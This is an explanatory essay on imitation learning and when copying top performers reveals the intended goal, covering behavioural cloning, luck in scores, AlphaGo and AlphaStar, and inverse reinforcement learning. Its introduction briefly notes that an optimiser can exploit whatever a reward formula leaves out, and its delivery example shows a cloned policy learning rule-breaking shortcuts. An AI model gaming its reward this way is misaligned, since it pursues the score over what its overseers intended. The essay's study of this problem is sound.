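# Learning Intended Goals from Top Performers: When Expert Behaviour Is a Sound Target for AI Training

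## Learning from people, and choosing whom to learn from

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from records of someone else performing it. The records may be games of Go, a driver's steering and braking, or a lawyer's model answer to a client's question. Researchers use it when people already do the task well and neither hand-written rules nor the machine's own trial and error looks promising.

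Anyone who builds a system that learns from people has to decide whom it should copy. They usually choose the people who get the best results, such as the highest-rated players or the fastest workers. This is often a good choice, but it rests on several assumptions that people rarely state, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

### Showing instead of writing down

The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning. A designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what happens, and the system tries different behaviours until it finds one that earns a high total. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that preferences are difficult to turn into a formula, and that an optimiser can exploit whatever the formula leaves out. Trial and error can also be expensive, or dangerous if the learner is a robot working next to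 people.

Driving, for example, requires balancing speed with leaving room for cyclists and knowing when to wave another car through. Millions of people do this acceptably and can demonstrate it, but almost none of them could write a formula for it. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, likewise consider imitation especially useful where a reward function would be hard to specify.

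Office work has the same problem, and describing the goal in words instead of a formula doesn't always solve it. In *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Sarah O'Connor describes an experiment at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. The firm wanted language models to search streams of news stories and financial documents for anything that might bear on its investment decisions. Variants of the leading general models got this right only about half the time, and better prompts didn't help. Bridgewater then used its own experts and data to fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model (train it further on examples of the task), and accuracy rose to about 85%. This is one firm's result on one task, but a plausible explanation is that the experts could make the judgement without being able to say fully how they made it.

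Imitation is sometimes the wrong method. As Gammelli and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning may do better when a system can practise freely in a good simulator. A system that copies an inconsistent or mediocre performer will also tend to be inconsistent or mediocre.

### The terms, and two ways to learn

A demonstrator is a person, or occasionally another AI model, whose recorded behaviour a system learns from. Most papers call the demonstrator an "expert", which assumes that experts are the right people to copy. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, include proficiency in their definition of the field. Gavenski and colleagues prefer "teacher" and state that a teacher need not have expert knowledge.

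A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. In modern systems it is usually a neural network. The score is the measured result used to rank demonstrators or their individual efforts, such as a chess rating or sales per month. The intended goal is what the people commissioning the system want done, including limits on how it is done. The score and the intended goal can coincide, but often the score covers only the part of the goal that was easy to measure.

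The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning. The designer collects pairs (s, a), each consisting of a situation s and the action a that the demonstrator took in it, and trains the policy π to predict the action from the situation. Training adjusts the policy to make this sum, the loss, as small as possible:

L(π) = Σ −log π(a | s), summed over all demonstrated pairs

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the action the demonstrator took. With natural logarithms, the pair adds about 0.11 to the loss if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. So training raises the probability of whatever the demonstrators did.

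This formula has no term for results, so an action counts because a demonstrator took it, whether it was brilliant, pointless or illegal. Where demonstrators disagree, a flexible enough policy ends up matching how often they take each action. If drivers stop at the line in 70 of 100 recorded arrivals at the same junction and roll through in the other 30, the policy with the lowest loss stops with probability 0.7. Changing who is in the dataset changes that probability directly, which is why the choice of demonstrators has such a large effect on the policy's behaviour.

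Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, then trains a policy to pursue that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast this search for "why" the demonstrator acts with cloning, which reproduces "how" they act. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and has some example routes from a skilled driver. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but that does not tell it what to do at an intersection the driver never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find features that the driver's routes share, such as higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, so that the robot can choose new routes with the same features. In the standard version, the designer lists the candidate features in advance and the algorithm estimates a weight for each. However, many different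 rewards can explain the same behaviour.

### Where selection enters

Real datasets include people who are good at the task and people who are bad at it, and even the good ones have off days. The common remedy is to filter the data before training. Gammelli and colleagues describe how to do this when each recorded episode, meaning one complete run of the task, comes with rewards. The designer adds up the rewards in each episode (possibly discounting later ones) and ranks the episodes by total. The designer then keeps a chosen top share, called the selection fraction q, and runs ordinary behavioural cloning on those episodes. With 10,000 episodes and q = 5%, the policy trains on only 500 of them.

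The designer can also rank people instead of episodes, and keep everything that the top q of demonstrators did. This keeps a champion's bad game and drops an average player's lucky one, while ranking episodes does the reverse. Softer versions keep all the data but multiply each action's term in the loss by an estimate of how much better that action was than the average action in the same situation.

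The designer turned to demonstrations because the goal was too hard to write down as a formula, but then uses a formula to rank the demonstrations and decide which to keep. The formula has less influence here than it would as a training objective, since it only selects among things people really did and doesn't drive an open-ended search. But the selection still ignores whatever the formula leaves out.

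### Go and StarCraft

Two of the best-known systems of the past decade began by copying strong players. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, is the clearer example. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used the cloning loss above to train a network on 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an online Go server. The network predicted the human move in 57.0% of held-out positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from other groups.

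The researchers then replaced imitation with self-play. A copy of the network played against earlier versions of itself and learned from wins and losses, which, in the paper's words, moved the policy "towards the correct goal of winning games". The retrained network won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated experts. Predicting the experts' moves was therefore a different target from winning, even though the experts were only trying to win.

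The finished program looks ahead through possible continuations, and the cloned network still suggested moves for this search better than the stronger retrained network did. Silver and colleagues guess that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning focuses on a single best one. The program beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

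StarCraft II, a video game in which players run an economy and an army in real time, needed human data more. According to Vice, DeepMind filtered games by player rating in two rounds, training AlphaStar first on 971,000 games by players in roughly the top 22%, and then on 16,000 more by players with still higher ratings. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the agent trained only by imitation rated above 84% of human players, which put it towards the lower end of the range of players it had copied. After 44 days of reinforcement learning against a league of other agents, the final version rated above 99.8%.

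Unlike AlphaGo Zero, agents trained with these methods apparently needed human games. A player who knows how to fight with ground units will do worse at first after switching to aircraft, and random experimentation is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct steps that make aircraft effective. In a smaller test on one map, Vinyals and colleagues measured what the human games contributed, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores zero. The full method scored 1,540 and pure imitation 936. Training with no human data reached 149, well below the game's own "Very Easy" opponent at 418. Human play also influenced training after the first stage, because reinforcement learning penalised the agents whenever their choices drifted from those of the imitating policy.

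### Buying and recording professional work

By 2026 an industry had grown around the same idea, with professionals in place of gamers. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys that October.

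凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature, gives the account of a contractor it calls Katya, a former freelance journalist who had moved into content marketing and then lost that work to AI. An AI interviewer questioned her about her CV. She agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer, then joined several hundred people on a project whose client the managers would not name. They made up questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took hours, and the project stopped two days after she started.

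A computer can check much of the work in software by running the code, but most other professional work rarely gives such clear feedback. No such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, so, as 凤凰网 explains, AI companies have spent billions of dollars getting professionals to write lists of criteria. Katya's team was therefore both showing what good work looks like and trying to write the goal down.

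Other companies record work as it happens. In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool to log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks as training data. Meta said that "our models need real examples of how people actually use [computers]" (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the tool, and Meta first let staff pause the logging for up to half an hour or apply for an exemption. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Meta had suspended the programme by September, after an internal leak exposed some of the collected data across the company.

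Selection here is looser than in Go, where a rating summarises hundreds of games with clear winners. Data companies advertise their contractors' CVs, which are less direct evidence of skill because they show that a university or an employer once thought well of the person. Meta's rationale required real performers, but not top ones.

### The inference in four steps

Put together, the case for copying top performers runs like this:

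1. The score shows skill. People with high scores got them mostly by being good at the task, and not through luck or easier conditions.
2. Skilled behaviour shows the intended goal. What these people do when they perform well is what the commissioners want done, in a manner they accept.
3. The learner can reproduce the behaviour. It has the information and the physical or computational means that the behaviour depends on.
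4. The behaviour carries over to new situations. What worked in the recordings still works, and is still acceptable, in cases that the recordings don't cover.

The argument needs all four steps to hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the whole argument has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴). The steps also need different checks. For instance, more data per demonstrator helps distinguish skill from luck, but it doesn't help when a robot arm can't bend like a human one.

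Go satisfies the first two steps almost by construction. Ratings are based on wins across many games, the intended goal is to win under the rules, and the server blocks illegal moves. The learner also sees the same board the players saw. AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that cloning strong players can work, but rather weak evidence about jobs where the score covers only part of what people want.

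Parcel delivery is one such job. Suppose a company employs 1,000 delivery drivers and wants a policy for a self-driving van. It has months of logs of every vehicle's position, speed, steering and braking. The intended goal is prompt delivery within traffic law and without endangering anyone, but the company scores drivers only on parcels delivered per hour. With q = 5%, it keeps the 50 fastest drivers and clones their driving.

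Those 50 are fast for different reasons. Some load the van in the order of the stops and know which entrance to use at each building. Some have routes where the addresses are close together, so their speed is weak evidence of skill (step 1). Some save time by speeding, rolling through stop signs and parking across cycle lanes. These drivers may well be skilled, but partly at things the company doesn't want (step 2). A few rely on a doorman who knows them and signs for everything, which no van can copy (step 3). A habit that is harmless on quiet suburban streets may do harm outside a school (step 4).

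The cloning loss doesn't distinguish between these behaviours. A rolled stop sign is one more pair of situation and action, and training lowers the loss by making the policy more likely to take that action. The ranking doesn't distinguish between them either, because a minute saved by rolling a stop sign adds as much to parcels per hour as a minute saved by sensible loading.

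## When a high score is good evidence of skill

The case for copying top performers starts with showing that their high scores reflect skill. Whether they do depends on how much luck affects the scores and how many times the designer measured each person. A simple model quantifies both effects.

### Skill plus luck

Suppose a delivery driver's score on one shift is the sum of two parts. Skill is the score the driver would average over an endless run of shifts. Luck is everything that varies from shift to shift, such as traffic, weather and how many customers are at home. It averages zero and has no connection to skill. Over n shifts, then:

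average score = skill + average luck over n shifts

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely something is spread. Good and bad shifts partly cancel, so the variance of average luck is the variance of luck on one shift divided by n. The share of the variance in average scores that comes from skill is therefore

r = skill variance / (skill variance + luck variance / n)

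The best straight-line prediction of skill from score has a slope equal to the covariance of the two (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the score. Luck has no connection to skill, so the covariance is simply the skill variance, and the slope is r. This gives

expected skill = mean + r × (score − mean)

The formula is exact if skill and luck both follow bell curves. If luck plays any part, r is below 1, so the estimate of a driver's skill is closer to the mean than the driver's score is. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

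If skill and single-shift luck have equal variances, r is 1/2 for one shift, and a driver who scores 30 above the mean on that shift has an expected skill 15 above the mean. If the driver instead averages 30 above the mean over nine shifts, r rises to 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9, and expected skill is 27 above the mean.

Selecting top scorers can still work rather well when half of the variation in single-shift scores is luck. As long as every driver has the same number of shifts and is exposed to the same amount of luck, drivers with higher scores have higher expected skill. If skill and luck are normally distributed, the top 5% of drivers on a single shift are on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in skill. The average would be nearly 2.0 for the top 5% by nine-shift average, and about 2.1 for the top 5% by true skill, if it could be measured.

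Ranking people by raw score is less reliable when their records differ in length. A driver who scores 40 above the mean on a single shift has an expected skill of 20 above, while one who averages 25 above over nine shifts has an expected skill of 22.5 above. Ranking them by raw score puts the driver with the lower expected skill first, and people with short records tend to fill the top of such rankings. Ranking single episodes instead of people sets n to 1 for every entry, so luck never averages out.

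More data doesn't correct for advantages that stay the same. A driver whose regular route has closely spaced addresses benefits on every shift, so the formula counts the effect of the route as skill, and a longer record only makes the company more confident in the mistake.

The harm from imitating a lucky demonstrator also depends on where the luck came from. If some drivers scored well because it didn't rain, they probably drove like everyone else, and a policy that clones them is just closer to average than the company hoped. The harm is greater when demonstrators got lucky by doing something in particular.

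### Why the very top can be worse than the next tier

Risky behaviour is the obvious way to attract extreme luck, good and bad. Imagine 950 steady drivers who average 100 points a shift with a standard deviation of 10. Another 50 drivers gamble on short cuts that sometimes save an hour and sometimes leave the van stuck behind a closed level crossing. They average only 95 points, but with a standard deviation of 30. If the company ranks everyone on one shift and scores follow bell curves, the drivers it keeps look roughly like this:

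| Selection fraction (q) | Drivers kept | Share who gamble | Average skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 8% | 99.6 |
| 5% | 50 | 23% | 98.9 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 95% | 95.3 |

Gamblers make up 5% of the workforce but nearly all of the top five. Drivers chosen at random would have an average skill of 99.75, higher than in any row of the table, partly because all the steady drivers in this example are equally skilled. In a real workforce their skill would vary, and selecting the top scorers would also find some of the better ones. But the stricter the cut, the more the spread of a person's results matters compared with their average.

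Organisation researchers have studied the same effect in competition between firms. The review *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a model James March published in 1991, in which firms' performances follow bell curves with different means and spreads. As the number of competitors grows, the firm with the widest spread becomes increasingly likely to win, almost regardless of its mean.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that top performers can have less merit, on average, than those just below them, even when nobody is competing or taking extra risks. *A normative theory of luck* explains that in their model, performance depends on a person's merit and on how strongly early results reinforce later ones. People differ less in merit than in the strength of this reinforcement. Where reinforcement is strong, a little early luck can grow into an enormous success. The most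 extreme results therefore come mainly from those settings and are weak evidence of merit, so the second-best performers have the highest expected merit.

A perfect score can be weaker evidence of skill than a slightly lower one. Suppose salespeople each pursue ten contracts. Half of them are skilled and have a 60% chance of winning a contract, while the rest have a 40% chance. In half of the markets, the result of each contract is independent of the others. In the other half, word of mouth is so strong that the result of the first contract decides the other nine. Both kinds of salesperson are equally common in both kinds of market. Almost everyone who wins all ten contracts works in a word-of-mouth market, and only about 60% of these winners are skilled. Winning exactly eight is possible only where the results are independent, and about 92% of the people with that score are skilled.

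Pop music may work a bit like this. *A normative theory of luck* cites Liu's analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next single. Chart positions also depend on promotion and fashion, so this is evidence about how well success predicts further success, and only indirectly about talent.

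Repeated selection doesn't necessarily help either. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens study a model where performance in each period is skill plus noise, and skill is unrelated to risk-taking. In this model, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall.

### People copy lucky winners

Offerman and Schotter (2009), in *Imitation and luck*, ran two experiments in which participants made a risky decision after seeing the choices of people who had already faced exactly the same problem. According to the 2007 working paper of the same title, luck affected each person's performance, and the experimenters displayed the earlier participants in order of success.

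One of the tasks was the takeover game, in which a bidder makes an offer for a company without knowing its value. In the standard version, the company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with all values equally likely, and one and a half times as much to the bidder. The owner knows the value and accepts any bid that covers it. A bid of 60 succeeds only if the company is worth 60 or less to the owner. Such a company is worth 30 to the owner on average and 45 to the bidder, so the bidder loses an average of 15. Every positive bid loses money on average for the same reason.

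A bidder who offers 60 and happens to get a company worth 60 to its owner makes a profit of 30, while someone who offers 20 can make at most 10. A ranking by profit will therefore tend to have lucky high bidders at the top and high bidders who lost money further down.

Offerman and Schotter found that "imitate the best" described behaviour well in both experiments, although it was not the optimal strategy in any of the tasks. People who could look at others' choices also appeared more risk-seeking than people who couldn't. They didn't necessarily like risk more, since copying the winners of a gamble is enough to produce the same behaviour.

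### Algorithms that count on luck

Machine-learning systems can make this mistake too. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) examines methods, such as the Decision Transformer, that train a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation and the episode's return (its total reward). The user then sets a high return as the target, and the model produces the actions that tended to go with such returns in the data. Cloning only the high-return episodes is a cruder way to do much the same thing.

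Their simplest example has three actions. A safe one always pays 1. A gamble pays 1 half the time and otherwise loses so much that it averages −2.5. A third action is another losing gamble that never pays exactly 1. Suppose the dataset holds 100 episodes of each, and the designer wants a policy that earns 1. Of the 150 episodes with that return, 100 used the safe action and 50 used the first gamble. A policy cloned from these episodes gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

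(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) ≈ −0.17

The policy trained on the filtered dataset loses money, even though every episode in that dataset earned 1. The filter removed the 50 episodes in which the same gamble failed, so the gamble always wins in the remaining data. Collecting a million episodes instead of 300 would not correct the error, because the proportions would stay the same.

Paster and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited data, a policy trained like this reliably reaches a target only if knowing that an episode reached the target doesn't help predict how the environment responded to the agent's actions. Returns usually don't meet this condition when chance affects them, because a high return is evidence of good luck.

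Their fix, called ESPER, replaces each episode's own return with the average return of episodes that show similar behaviour. In the example, the safe episodes average 1 and the first gamble's episodes average −2.5, so a model given a target of 1 picks the safe action every time.

Grouping is harder when episodes are long and no two are alike. ESPER sorts them with a neural network trained on two opposing objectives. The group label should help to predict what the agent did, so that the groups reflect behaviour, but it should not help a second network predict what the environment did next, which keeps luck out of the groups. ESPER then calculates the average return for each group and trains the policy on those averages.

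Paster and colleagues tried this on the gamble and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column, and some of the training data came from a policy that always played there. Stacking pieces in that column works if the opponent neglects it and fails otherwise. ESPER averaged 0.99, where 1 means winning every game. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the Decision Transformer, 0.8 in its results table and no more than 0.2 in the text. Both are well below ESPER's score.

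In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the Decision Transformer won 57% of games at its best setting, and ESPER won 81%. The Decision Transformer did no better when trained on all five million available steps than when trained on 5% of them.

ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, and its training, which uses opposing objectives, is sensitive to the exact settings. It also needs enough similar episodes to average over, so it can learn little about a tactic that appears only once, whether brilliant or reckless.

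Researchers could easily overlook the problem because most standard tests at the time involved little or no chance. In simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, an action sequence that worked once will usually work again, so good results from filtering there are weak evidence that it will work where chance matters more, such as in traffic or with customers.

### How much to copy

Economists had already asked which imitation rules are safe. Schlag (1998), in *Why Imitate, and If So, How?*, considers people who repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain payoffs. After each round, each person sees one other person's action and payoff, and nobody remembers earlier rounds. Schlag looks for a rule that never lowers expected payoffs from one round to the next, whatever the odds of each action's payoffs.

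The rule "copy anyone who did better than you" fails this test. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 100, a safe action always gives 60, and a gamble gives 100 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. The gamble averages 55, so the safe action is better. But a safe player who meets a gambler switches 55% of the time, because that is how often the gamble succeeds. A gambler who meets a safe player switches only 45% of the time. With equal numbers of each, more people switch to the worse action than away from it.

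The rule can also make people too cautious. In Schlag's example, people choose between a safe action with a low payoff and a gamble that pays more on average but loses more than half the time, and they abandon the gamble.

Schlag proves that the best rule is never to copy someone who did worse, and to copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. In the first example, a safe player who sees a gambler win 100 is 40 points behind and switches with probability 0.4. The gambler wins in 55% of meetings, so the overall chance of switching to the gamble is 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. A gambler who got nothing is 60 points behind and switches with probability 0.6, so the overall chance of switching to the safe action is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. The net movement is now towards the safe action, and its size, 0.05, equals the difference between the average payoffs, 60 and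 55, divided by the range of 100. Because the rule is linear in payoffs, luck cancels out on average even though nobody sees the averages. In a large population whose members meet at random, nearly everyone ends up using the best action that someone was using at the start.

People can apply the rule only if they know the range of possible payoffs. The rule is also designed for someone with a single observation and no memory. A follow-up, *Which one should I imitate?*, changes the model somewhat and finds that a variant of the proportional rule is again optimal.

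A company with thousands of logs can do better by calculating averages. When that isn't possible, similar arithmetic gives a reason to weight demonstrations by score rather than apply a strict cut. If the logs contain equal numbers of episodes of the safe action and the gamble above, the best quarter contains only winning gambles, and a policy cloned from it will always gamble. If the company keeps every episode and weights it by its payoff, the safe action gets a total weight of 60 for every 55 that the gamble gets. The policy then chooses the safe action, which is the right one, about 52% of the time.

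### A favourable case: customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known workplace study of an AI system that learned from strong performers. It covers 5,172 customer-support workers, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Another firm supplied an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The supplier had fine-tuned the model on past chats labelled with outcomes, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore.

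Luck should have had little influence on who counted as a strong agent in this job. The company assigned chats to whoever was free, so nobody got a permanently easier set of customers, and the work was fairly uniform. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill by ranking agents on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction, then averaging the ranks over three months. A full-time agent handling a little over two chats an hour would complete roughly a thousand in that time. Using three measures also made it harder to rank highly by rushing customers off the chat.

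The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with similar agents who didn't. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month solved about 0.7 more problems per hour with the assistant, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. Agents with the assistant did as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six.

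This is the pattern to expect if the model had picked up good habits from strong agents and passed them on. For instance, strong agents tend to ask more questions before they propose a solution. Low-skilled agents also began to write more like high-skilled ones. When technical faults cut off the suggestions, agents who had used the assistant for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, which suggests they had learned something.

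Regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern. Agents who scored badly before the assistant arrived had probably been unlucky as well as unskilled, and would have improved without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by plotting problems solved per hour before and after the assistant arrived. Productivity rose among strong, middling and weak agents, whereas regression to the mean would have lowered it among the strong ones.

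The quality of the top agents' work did fall slightly, with small but statistically significant drops in the share of problems they solved and in customer satisfaction. The researchers say the assistant's suggestions may distract these agents or tempt them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Part of the decline may be regression to the mean, since the check for that covered only problems solved per hour. If the decline is real, it matters for later versions of the assistant, because the assistant is trained on the top agents' chats.

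The study doesn't show how much the extra weight on top performers added. Nobody built a second assistant from average agents' chats for comparison, and the firm separately trained the model to favour empathetic replies and avoid unprofessional language. Human agents also made the final decision, and on average they followed only 38% of the suggestions. The results do support learning from a workforce where good work can be identified from the data.

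### When selection by score finds skill

Customer support meets most of the conditions in the models above. Each person has a long record, people work in similar circumstances, and a lucky result on one chat doesn't make the next one easier. It also helps if everyone's results vary by about the same amount. If they don't, a designer can compare people's averages and spreads separately, and choose a moderate selection fraction so that a few extreme results don't determine the whole dataset.

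A company can estimate r from its own records. Suppose the delivery firm has 18 shifts for each driver. It can pick the top 5% of drivers by their scores on odd-numbered shifts, then check the same drivers' scores on even-numbered shifts. If they averaged 30 points above the mean in the first set and 27 above in the second, about nine-tenths of their lead persisted. If their average fell to 10 above, most of the lead was luck, and the firm needs longer records before it decides whom to copy.

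This check won't detect a lead that comes from an easy route, because the route is the same on odd and even days. To detect that, the company has to compare drivers who share a route or have drivers swap routes. The check also won't detect a score that misses part of the goal, since a driver who gains time by rolling through stop signs will gain it on both odd and even days.

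## What expert behaviour does and does not reveal about the goal

Even if the top scorers are skilled, copying them makes sense only if their behaviour reveals the intended goal. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer goals from behaviour, so they have had to work out how much an expert's behaviour reveals about the goal.

### One shortcut, many goals

Picture a small park with six squares:

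| Path | Exit |
|---|---|
| Path | Flower bed |
| Path | Start |

A walker takes two steps from the start to the exit, straight across the flower bed. Going round by the path would take four. The next table gives four rewards the walker might be pursuing, with the total for each route. In the first three, every step subtracts 1 point and the walk continues until the walker leaves the park.

| Possible reward | Across the flowers | Round by the path |
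|---|---|---|
| Reach the exit (10 points for leaving) | 8 | 6 |
| Cross the flower bed (10 points for the first step on the flowers) | 8 | −4 |
| Reach the exit (10 points) but avoid the flowers (lose 1 point) | 7 | 6 |
| Zero for everything | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut is optimal under all four rewards. With the second, the walker gets nothing for leaving and leaves only because it loses points for each further step. With the third, the walker dislikes trampling flowers, but not enough to walk two extra squares. With the fourth, all routes are equally good.

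Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, this set always includes a reward of zero everywhere. In tasks that never end, it also includes every other constant reward. A designer can exclude zero by requiring the observed behaviour to be the only optimal behaviour, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of the paper, notes that rewards arbitrarily close to zero still qualify. In the park, a reward consisting only of a penalty of a millionth of a point per step would qualify.

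Let f be the number of points the walker gets from stepping on the flowers. The shortcut saves two steps, so it beats the path by 2 + f points. A walker who takes the shortcut reveals only that f is at least −2.

These differences matter once the layout changes. If the start and the exit are both in the left-hand column, a walker who just wants to leave goes straight up the path. A walker who gets 10 points for the flowers makes a detour to cross them. Watching the walker in both parks would show which of these two goals it has, but demonstrations from the first park alone can't.

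Rolling through a stop sign is a similar shortcut. A driver who does it every time may enjoy it, may not care, or may slightly dislike the risk. The behaviour only rules out a strong dislike. The company strongly objects to it, but inverse reinforcement learning recovers at best the demonstrator's goal, in this case the driver's. If the designer treats that as the intended goal, the system will learn that stop signs hardly matter.

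### How habits turn into preferences

Even experts make mistakes, so most methods allow for some. The usual choice is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and the symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are proportional to the right-hand side and add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and their choices approach perfection as β grows (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*). If one option is worth 1 point more than the only alternative, a person with β = 0.1 picks it 52% of the time, and a person with β = 5 picks it 99% of the time.

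Suppose one of the fast drivers always circles the block before parking, a habit from an old job in a crowded district. Either the loop is a mistake that loses the driver 1 point, or the driver likes it and gains 1 point. Under the noisy-rational model, each loop multiplies the odds that the driver likes it, rather than being mistaken, by e^β. That factor is about 148 when β = 5 but only about 1.1 when β = 0.1.

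A designer who has carefully picked the top performers will naturally set β high, because they are supposed to make few mistakes. The algorithm then interprets their quirks as goals. A low β helps for a while, but even with β = 0.1, the factor after 100 loops is e^10, or about 22,000. The model treats every mistake as independent, so it can't account for someone who makes the same mistake every day.

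Chan and colleagues used simulated people to measure how badly an observer can misjudge someone's goals from their behaviour, since nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the observer's estimate. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the few steps they plan ahead. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one. Across the simulations, this kind of error could leave the observer with a worse estimate than the initial guess they held before seeing any behaviour.

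### Goals and mistakes come as a package

More data on a person's behaviour may not be enough to reveal what they want. In a post on what he calls the "easy goal inference problem", AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano supposes that we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. He thinks that extracting a reasonable approximation of what that person wants would still be a wide open problem.

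Christiano argues that because the table predicts the person perfectly, a system that uses it can do exactly as well as the person, mistakes included. To do better, the system needs a model of the person's mistakes, so that it knows which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to drop. Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but here the predictions are already perfect. He concludes that "the error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." He also doubts that describing how people depart from their goals would be any easier than describing all of their behaviour.

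The argument is weaker if the aim is only to match an expert, which is often all a company wants from cloning. Christiano also makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doesn't expect the same method to work for designing a city or running a company.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem as a theorem. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's competence and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer R from it.

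For any reward at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. For the delivery driver, all of these descriptions predict exactly the same driving:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Deliver parcels quickly and safely | Competent, with some bad habits |
| Deliver parcels slowly and dangerously | Does whatever would best serve the opposite of the goal, with the same bad habits |
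| None | Drives this way whatever the goal |
| Do exactly what the driver does, for a point each time | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this principle doesn't rule out the last three rows, though most people would dismiss them as silly, perhaps because they seem needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of goal and planner determines the driver's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The last two rows are close to this minimum, since a programmer could build them from a record of the behaviour with very little extra code. The second row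 only reverses the signs in the first, so it's about as simple as the first.

The sensible description is probably longer than these because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim without proving it, and their results assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The reversed goal is a serious problem even if this claim is wrong.

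Watching the same person in more places can resolve the flower bed puzzle, but it doesn't necessarily resolve this ambiguity. The observations would still fit a driver who secretly wants to be late and fails everywhere. Asking the driver doesn't solve the problem either, because an answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that people report their goals accurately. The observer needs beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", and can't get them from observation alone.

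### Do modest assumptions solve it?

People regularly attribute goals to each other and often agree about what those goals are. For example, they assume that a driver who arrives on time was not trying to be late. A natural reply to the theorem is therefore that it only rules out inferring goals without any assumptions, and that a few harmless ones would be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that, with minimal assumptions, we can infer the rest from data.

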